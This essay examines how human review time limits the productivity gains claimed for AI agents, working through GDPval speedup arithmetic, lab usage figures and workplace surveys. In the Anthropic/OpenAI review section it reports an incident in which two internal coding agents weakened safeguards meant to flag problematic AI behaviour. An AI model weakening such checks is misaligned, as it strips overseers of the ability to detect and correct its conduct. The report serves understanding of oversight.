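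OpenAI described an earlier version of its method in September. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and the results excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes. Those may well be the tasks that people find hardest to check. The September post gives success and intervention rates but no checking times.

The time an agent saves depends on its success rate and on how long review takes. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand. With an agent, the researcher spends 10 minutes on instructions and 30 minutes checking the result, and does the whole task by hand if the agent has failed. At the March success rate of 23%, the task takes 179 minutes on average, about 1% less than by hand. At the October rate of 46%, it takes 137 minutes, or 24% less. If checking takes an hour instead, the saving at the October rate falls to 7%, and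 at the March rate the task takes 16% longer than by hand.

This example is too pessimistic in that a researcher can often rescue a failing task with a few instructions. In the six months covered by OpenAI's September post, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. But the example also assumes that 30 minutes is enough to recognise every failure, which is too optimistic.

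OpenAI's researchers probably cannot check everything their agents do in detail. The Rundown AI reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or about 46 hours, per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about 10 minutes for each hour of it. Some work needs much less checking, since an agent may watch a training run for hours and report only that nothing went wrong. But researchers who run four or more agents at once may still struggle to read long code changes from each.

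In interviews, researchers complained about "AI slop" and the agents' poor judgement in research. But in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. The question was hypothetical and asked about how useful the agents feel, so the answers have some of the same weaknesses as the METR developers' estimates of their own speed.

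Agents may also save time for people other than the researchers using them. OpenAI's September post reports that fewer researchers were attending the sessions where colleagues helped them fix problems with their experiments, and that one team had stopped holding these sessions. A comparison of how long each researcher took to finish a task would not include any time those colleagues saved.

### How AI laboratories review the code

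Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to its own systems. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's leaders estimate Claude writes more than 90% of all the company's code, including scripts and experiments. Engineers direct the work and review the results.

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Reading all of it as carefully as before would take eight times as long, so an engineer who used to spend 45 minutes a day reading colleagues' code would need six hours. Engineers who no longer write code have more time to read it, but they also have to write instructions and decide what to build. They probably now read many changes faster, or leave more of the checking to tests and other AI systems.

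Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. In a March 2026 survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks even that is a little high. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates from the extra code that coding agents have at least doubled how much each Anthropic researcher effectively gets done, but others at METR disagree.

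Kwa's calculation assumes that a line of code today is as good and as concise as one from before 2025, which is open to doubt. In METR's first trial, developers with AI wrote 47% more code for the same amount of expected work, although that difference could be due to chance. If Anthropic's code had become wordier to the same degree, eight times as many lines would be equivalent to only 5.4 times as many of the older lines, and reviewers would have to read the extra lines too.

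At Anthropic, review can also mean approving an action instead of reading code. The Rundown AI describes a case in which Claude found the fault in a broken data pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. This saves a lot of effort if the engineer can rely on Claude's tests, but much less if the engineer has to diagnose the fault again to be sure the repair is right.

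In OpenAI's September post, people likewise make the main decisions. They set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. They base these decisions on code and results that agents increasingly produce. OpenAI disclosed in an October incident report, covered by EconoTimes, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Ordinary tests may miss such changes because the software can work normally with weaker safeguards. Reviewers therefore have to look for changes that make later problems harder to detect, as well as for bugs.

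OpenAI's mathematical results still needed checking after the company released them on October 6. According to The Rundown AI, the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error in an argument that other work depended on, and revised 14 more. OpenAI had released many of its proofs in a formal version that a computer can check line by line. Software tests are much less thorough, so a similar mistake in code could take longer to find.

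Another way to account for review is to measure how fast research advances, since time lost to checking or to faulty code would slow it down. The Rundown AI describes an assessment of Anthropic, published by METR in November, which found that the company's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI assistance probably explains most of the acceleration, but the assessment was not a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result suggests that review has not cancelled out the gains from AI at Anthropic, but it doesn't show how many hours people spend reviewing or how many defects they miss.

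## From a reviewer's minutes to claims about productivity

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a test of how well AI models do professional work. Its 1,320 tasks come from 44 occupations and include legal briefs, engineering blueprints and nursing care plans. OpenAI's announcement, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), reports that leading models could complete the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, at about a hundredth of the cost, but notes that these figures leave out human oversight. In OpenAI's paper on the test, which includes oversight, GPT-5 makes experts only 1.12 to 1.39 times faster.

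### From 100 times faster to 1.12

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes this calculation for 220 of the tasks. Experts reported that a task took them 404 minutes on average. GPT-5 was about 90 times faster, which works out to about 4.5 minutes. Other experts then compared GPT-5's version with the human one, without knowing which was which, and preferred GPT-5's 39% of the time. They spent an average of 109 minutes on a task the first time they judged it, and the paper uses that as its estimate of review time.

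They then consider an expert who gets a draft from GPT-5, reviews it, and does the whole task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. They count a draft as good enough if it beat the human version. The average time per task is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes

which makes the expert 404/360, or 1.12, times faster. The expert could also keep asking for new drafts until one passes. At a 39% success rate, this takes 2.6 drafts on average, each costing 113.5 minutes to produce and review, for a total of 291 minutes.

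| What the time includes | Minutes per task | Speedup | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's drafting only | 4.5 | 90 | 99% |
| Drafting and review, if every draft passes | 113.5 | 3.56 | 72% |
| Drafting and review, repeated until a draft passes | 291 | 1.39 | 28% |
| One draft, review, and a full redo if it fails | 360 | 1.12 | 11% |

The 3.56 is the *speedup ceiling*, the most that a better model can speed up the work while the human time for instructing, waiting and reviewing stays fixed:

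speedup ceiling = unaided time ÷ (instructing + waiting + checking)

Lijo derives the ceiling from GDPval's figures and compares it to Amdahl's law in computing, under which the part of a program that can't be sped up limits how fast the whole program can run. Even if GPT-5 drafted instantly, the ceiling would rise only to 404/109, or about 3.7.

By the same figures, drafting and review take 28% as long as doing the task by hand, so requesting a draft saves time only if more than 28% of drafts pass. GPT-4o, an older model, was the fastest of the four models in the analysis, drafting 327 times faster than the experts, but its drafts won only 12.5% of comparisons. With one draft and a full redo of failures, it was the only model that made the expert slower (0.87 times the unaided speed).

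The 1.12 speedup may be too low, because few failed drafts need a complete redo. When experts re-examined drafts that had lost to the human version, they most often rated them acceptable but weaker. Only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the expert redid only the drafts with those ratings, the average time would fall to 185 minutes and the speedup would be 2.2. Lijo allows fixing a failed draft to take anywhere from no time to as long as a full redo, and concludes only that the speedup lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Patwardhan and colleagues also leave out the time normally spent reviewing a human expert's work.

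Other simplifications favour the AI. The tasks came with all the context the model needed, and the researchers didn't count the time spent writing it. When they cut the instructions to 42% of their length, GPT-5 did worse. GPT-5 also won less often on long tasks, which take the longest to redo. Suppose half the tasks take 100 minutes and GPT-5 succeeds at 50% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds at 28%. The averages are still 404 minutes and 39%, but the speedup falls from 1.12 to 1.03.

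The 109 minutes could be more or less than a reviewer would need. The graders had to learn about an unfamiliar task, compare at least two versions and explain their choice, while a manager who set the task would already know what it required. But the graders also had a finished human version to compare with the AI's, which a reviewer would not have.

The calculation also assumes that review catches every bad draft. Experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts, or roughly 1.8% of all drafts, as catastrophic, which includes a wrong diagnosis and an insult to a customer. If the only purpose of a 109-minute review were to catch these drafts, catching one would take about 100 hours. A hospital would probably spend that long to prevent a wrong diagnosis, but few shops would do so to avoid insulting a customer.

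### What a newer model changes

Newer models pass more often. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports that graders rated GPT-5.2's version as good as or better than the expert's in 70.9% of comparisons. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5. The figure for GPT-5 is 38.8%, close to the 39% in the paper.

The table below shows the results for one draft if the task still takes an expert 404 minutes and a review still takes 109. It leaves out waiting time, on the assumption that the expert does other work while the AI drafts.

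| | Drafts as good as the expert's | Human time per task | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 355 minutes | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 227 minutes | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85% | 170 minutes | 2.4 |
| A perfect model | 100% | 109 minutes | 3.7 |

The result for GPT-5.2 depends heavily on ties. The model clearly beat the expert in only 49.8% of comparisons, and if an employer accepted only those drafts, the speedup would be 1.3. But a draft as good as an expert's is normally good enough to use, so it makes sense to count ties.

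A newer model changes the pass rate and the drafting time but not how long the task takes by hand, and it shortens review only if its output is easier to check. With GPT-5.5, review accounts for 109 of the 170 minutes. Halving the review time would raise the speedup to 3.5, almost as much as eliminating every remaining failure would. OpenAI's launch pages for these models give new pass rates but no new review times. Better formatting may have made review faster since 2025, while subtler mistakes may have made it slower.

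Drafting has become slower as models do more work on each task. OpenAI advertised GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as experts, compared with about 100 times three months earlier. At 11 times, a draft takes 37 minutes, and the ceiling on the speedup would be 2.8 times for an expert who only waited. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use. The saving now depends significantly on whether the worker can do something useful during the wait.

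A newer model can also do worse at this kind of work. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, do not include GDPval. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, ran its own version of the test and found that Astra scored about 45 Elo points below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap of that size means Sol would win about 56% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra also took about half as many steps per task as Sol.

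### How much one reviewer can get through

A reviewer who spends 109 minutes on each item can review about four in an eight-hour day. GPT-5 could draft 107 items in the same eight hours, enough to keep 24 reviewers busy. If it drafted twice as fast, the review queue would grow, but reviewers would not get through any more items.

That assumes every draft passes. At GPT-5.5's pass rate, the reviewer also has to redo some tasks by hand and finishes about 2.8 a day, compared with 1.2 without AI. A team of ten could go from 12 tasks a day to 28. But a manager who knows the AI can draft hundreds a day may set a target of 100. Each reviewer would then have 48 minutes per item and no time to redo anything, so the team could meet the target only by checking less.

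The gain for a whole job is smaller still, because people also do other work. Suppose a worker spends 16 hours of a 40-hour week on tasks like those in GDPval, and AI makes those tasks 2.4 times faster. They now take 6.7 hours, and the week's work takes 30.7. The employer can truthfully claim that AI makes the tasks 2.4 times faster, but the whole job goes only 1.3 times faster.

### Is human checking the scarce resource?

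Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu argue that a similar limit applies to the whole economy. Murray describes their paper for MIT Sloan, where Catalini works, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*. They argue that AI has made work cheap to produce, but that judging its quality still takes human time and experience. They point out that AI's accuracy on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, rose from 4.4% to 71.7% in a year, while people's capacity to check code stayed limited.

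They expect competition to push firms into using output that nobody has checked properly, which lets hidden errors accumulate. The firms that profit will be those that understand the risks and can take responsibility for the results, which Catalini calls "liability as a service". The supply of good reviewers may also shrink, because people learn to check work by first doing it as juniors. The paper cites research in which employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 16%.

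The argument is strongest for work like GDPval's, where each item is different and an expert has to read it. The SWE-bench figures support it less well because automated tests mark the answers, so checking takes almost no human time. The fall in junior employment could eventually reduce the number of experienced reviewers, but the figure alone doesn't show that AI caused it.

One way organisations can stretch their reviewers' time is to have them read only some of the output. A reviewer who reads one item in ten can cover about 44 a day instead of four, although most errors in the unread items will go unnoticed. OpenAI's communications team has AI handle low-risk requests for speakers automatically and send the others to a person. This saves effort without much danger if the AI judges the risk correctly, which staff can check by reading a sample of the requests it classified as low-risk.

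OpenAI's finance team used AI to go through 71,637 pages of tax forms and finished two weeks sooner than the year before. At one minute per page, a person would need about 1,200 hours to read everything, so the time saved probably depended on people leaving many pages unread.

Automated tests take time to write but can then check any number of items. If they take 20 hours to write and cut review from 109 minutes per item to 55, they save time overall from the 23rd item onwards. They therefore suit a monthly report in a fixed format, but not a one-off legal brief. Murray reports that companies have so far adopted AI mainly for work that people can check quickly, which suggests that they already consider how long checking takes.

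A second AI can also do some of the reviewing. Catalini and colleagues call this a "tempting shortcut", because two systems that share assumptions may make the same mistakes. Suppose 100 drafts contain ten errors and an AI reviewer normally catches 80%. The organisation would expect two errors to remain. But if five of the ten come from an assumption that the reviewer shares, it will miss those five and catch only four of the others. Six errors will then remain, three times as many as expected.

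Some evidence suggests that AI reviewers are still useful. Patwardhan and colleagues trained an AI grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. These figures measure agreement about which version is better, not how many errors the grader catches, and OpenAI does not consider the grader reliable enough to replace experts. GPT-5 also did better when prompted to inspect its files before handing them over. The share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and its win rate in comparisons rose by 5 percentage points, which would save the human expert about 20 minutes of redoing work per task.

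AI reviewers can also be misled. Lijo cites work by Alexopoulos and colleagues in which AI systems reviewing code found fewer security flaws when the code came with reassuring information. Removing the information restored their performance, but warning them about it did not. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer should therefore probably hide the drafter's track record from it.

Human checking is likely to remain scarce for one-off work in which mistakes have serious consequences and no test exists. For other work, the ceiling depends on how much of the checking people can hand over. If an AI reviewer safely halved the 109 minutes of human review, the ceiling for GDPval tasks would double to 7.4.

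### Work passed on to colleagues

A worker can also get around the limit by leaving the checking to someone else. *AI Debt* compares this to borrowing. The sender saves time now, the debt grows with interest, and often another person has to repay it. Suppose an employee saves 30 minutes by sending out an unchecked report, and three colleagues each spend 15 minutes working out what is wrong with it. The company has lost 15 minutes overall, but if it asks the employee how much time AI saves, the employee will report saving 30 minutes.

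*Workslop* is AI-generated work that looks polished but lacks the substance to be useful, such as a well-formatted report that makes no sense. Accounting Today's *Time saved by AI partially canceled out by time spent checking AI* cites a September 2025 survey by the coaching company BetterUp and the Stanford Social Media Lab, in which 40% of 1,150 full-time US employees said they had received workslop in the previous month. Colleagues of equal rank sent it to each other in 40% of cases, and staff sent it to their managers in 18%.

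The survey shows that the problem is common, but not how much time it takes. Someone who received one bad document and someone who received twenty both count towards the 40%. If a typical recipient spent two hours a month on repairs, that would be a little over 1% of their working time. Recipients may also have guessed wrongly that a colleague used AI, and people sent each other poor work before AI existed. To measure the extra time, researchers would need to compare how long people spend repairing colleagues' work with and without AI.

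### Time savings, pay and new tasks

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI chatbots and linked their answers to official data on pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations. They could rule out average effects larger than about 1%.

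Three per cent of a 37-hour week is just over an hour, and workers can save that much time without any effect on their pay. A worker with a fixed contract who finishes an hour early will usually do something else rather than go home, and the employer may not raise their pay. The lack of an effect on pay suggests that few workers had turned the time saved into higher earnings by 2024, when the second survey took place, but it doesn't show that they saved no time. Chatbots at that time could do much less than current agents.

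Humlum and Vestergaard also found that chatbots had created new tasks for about 8% of workers, including some who did not use them. Teachers, for example, now spend time working out whether students wrote their homework with ChatGPT. Asking only users how much time they save would miss this work.

### Surveys about time spent checking

Several software companies have published surveys in which checking takes up a large part of the time saved. Accounting Today summarises four of them:

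| Sponsor and its business | What respondents reported on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workday, personnel and finance software | Correcting, clarifying and rewriting poor AI output | Uses up 37% of the time saved |
| Foxit, document software | Hours saved and hours spent validating output, per week | Executives: 4.6 saved, 4.3 spent. Other users: 3.6 saved, 3.8 spent |
| Sage, accounting software | Hours spent on verification | 48% spend 15 or more per week |
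| Insightsoftware, accounting software | Whether checking AI output creates extra work | 20% said frequently, 63% sometimes |

Accounting Today does not quote the questions, so it is unclear whether Foxit's respondents had already subtracted their checking time from the time savings they reported. The survey in the Miami Herald has the same problem. Ordinary users gained 3.6 hours a week if they had subtracted it and lost 14 minutes if they had not.

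According to OpenAI's launch page for GPT-5.2, the average ChatGPT Enterprise user reports saving 40 to 60 minutes a day. Over a five-day week, that is 3.3 to 5 hours, almost the same as the 3.6 to 4.6 hours in Foxit's survey. Users seem to agree roughly on how much time they save, but the headlines differ because Foxit subtracts the time spent checking and OpenAI does not mention it.

Workday's 37% mainly covers repairing AI output, and Foxit's hours cover checking it. The two shouldn't be added, because they come from different people answering different questions. Sage's figure is even harder to interpret, because finance staff spent many hours verifying numbers before they had AI. The 19% who report more than 30 hours a week may be counting much of their ordinary job.

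All the sponsors have something to sell. A finding that AI output takes a lot of work to check may help a company sell software that promises to make checking easier, while OpenAI benefits if customers think its models save a lot of time. These interests may influence which questions the companies ask and which answers they publicise, though they don't make any of the numbers wrong.

Workers can overestimate the saving, as the developers in METR's first trial did. They may also underestimate it if they remember an annoying hour of repairs better than the routine tasks that went smoothly, or blame the AI for checks they would have done anyway. These errors are unlikely to cancel out exactly, so a large survey can give a precise average that is still wrong.

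### What a sound claim reports

Lijo proposes a checklist for claims about time saved. Combined with the problems above, it suggests that a sound claim should report:

- which tasks and workers it covers, and who chose them
- human time with and without AI, measured up to the finished product, including time that colleagues spend on checking and repairs
- how much of the output people read
- how many errors remain in the finished work with and without AI, according to someone who doesn't know which is which
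- whether "faster" refers to total hours or to the typical task
- the range of uncertainty, and the cost of the AI in money

Selecting tasks by how well an AI performed on them can inflate its measured success rate. OpenAI reasonably expects AI to save time especially on tasks where models are strongest, but someone has to identify those tasks. In Lijo's example, an AI has an 80% chance of succeeding on each of 200 tasks. If researchers test each task ten times and select those with at least nine successes, they will pick about 38% of the tasks and measure a 93% success rate on them. The true rate on those tasks is still 80%, because the AI did better on them only by chance. Researchers can avoid this error by selecting tasks with one set of tests and measuring success with another.

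Productivity claims need to report errors alongside time saved, because either figure alone can mislead. Lijo reanalyses an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. A company could advertise the 30% time saving, but it disappears if a wrong answer takes more than 47 minutes to correct (the break-even defect cost).

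The opposite happened in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Lijo also cites. Physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case, but their reasoning scores were 6.5% higher. Judged on time alone, GPT-4 would have looked like a failure.

A trial also has to be large enough to detect the claimed effect. Lijo calculates that a trial the size of METR's first one can reliably detect only a difference of about 25% or more. To detect a 10% difference, it would need about 1,350 tasks instead of 246, and many more developers. A company that tries an AI tool on a few dozen tasks and reports a 10% saving therefore has very little evidence for it. A claim that nobody needs to review the output requires a long run of audited drafts without a defect.

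On GDPval's 220 well-specified tasks, experts would need an estimated 360 minutes per task instead of 404 if they reviewed one GPT-5 draft and redid every task where the draft was judged worse than a human version. This estimate leaves out the time they would spend writing instructions, and the researchers did not measure how many errors would remain after review. A sound headline about GDPval would therefore need more detail than "100 times faster".
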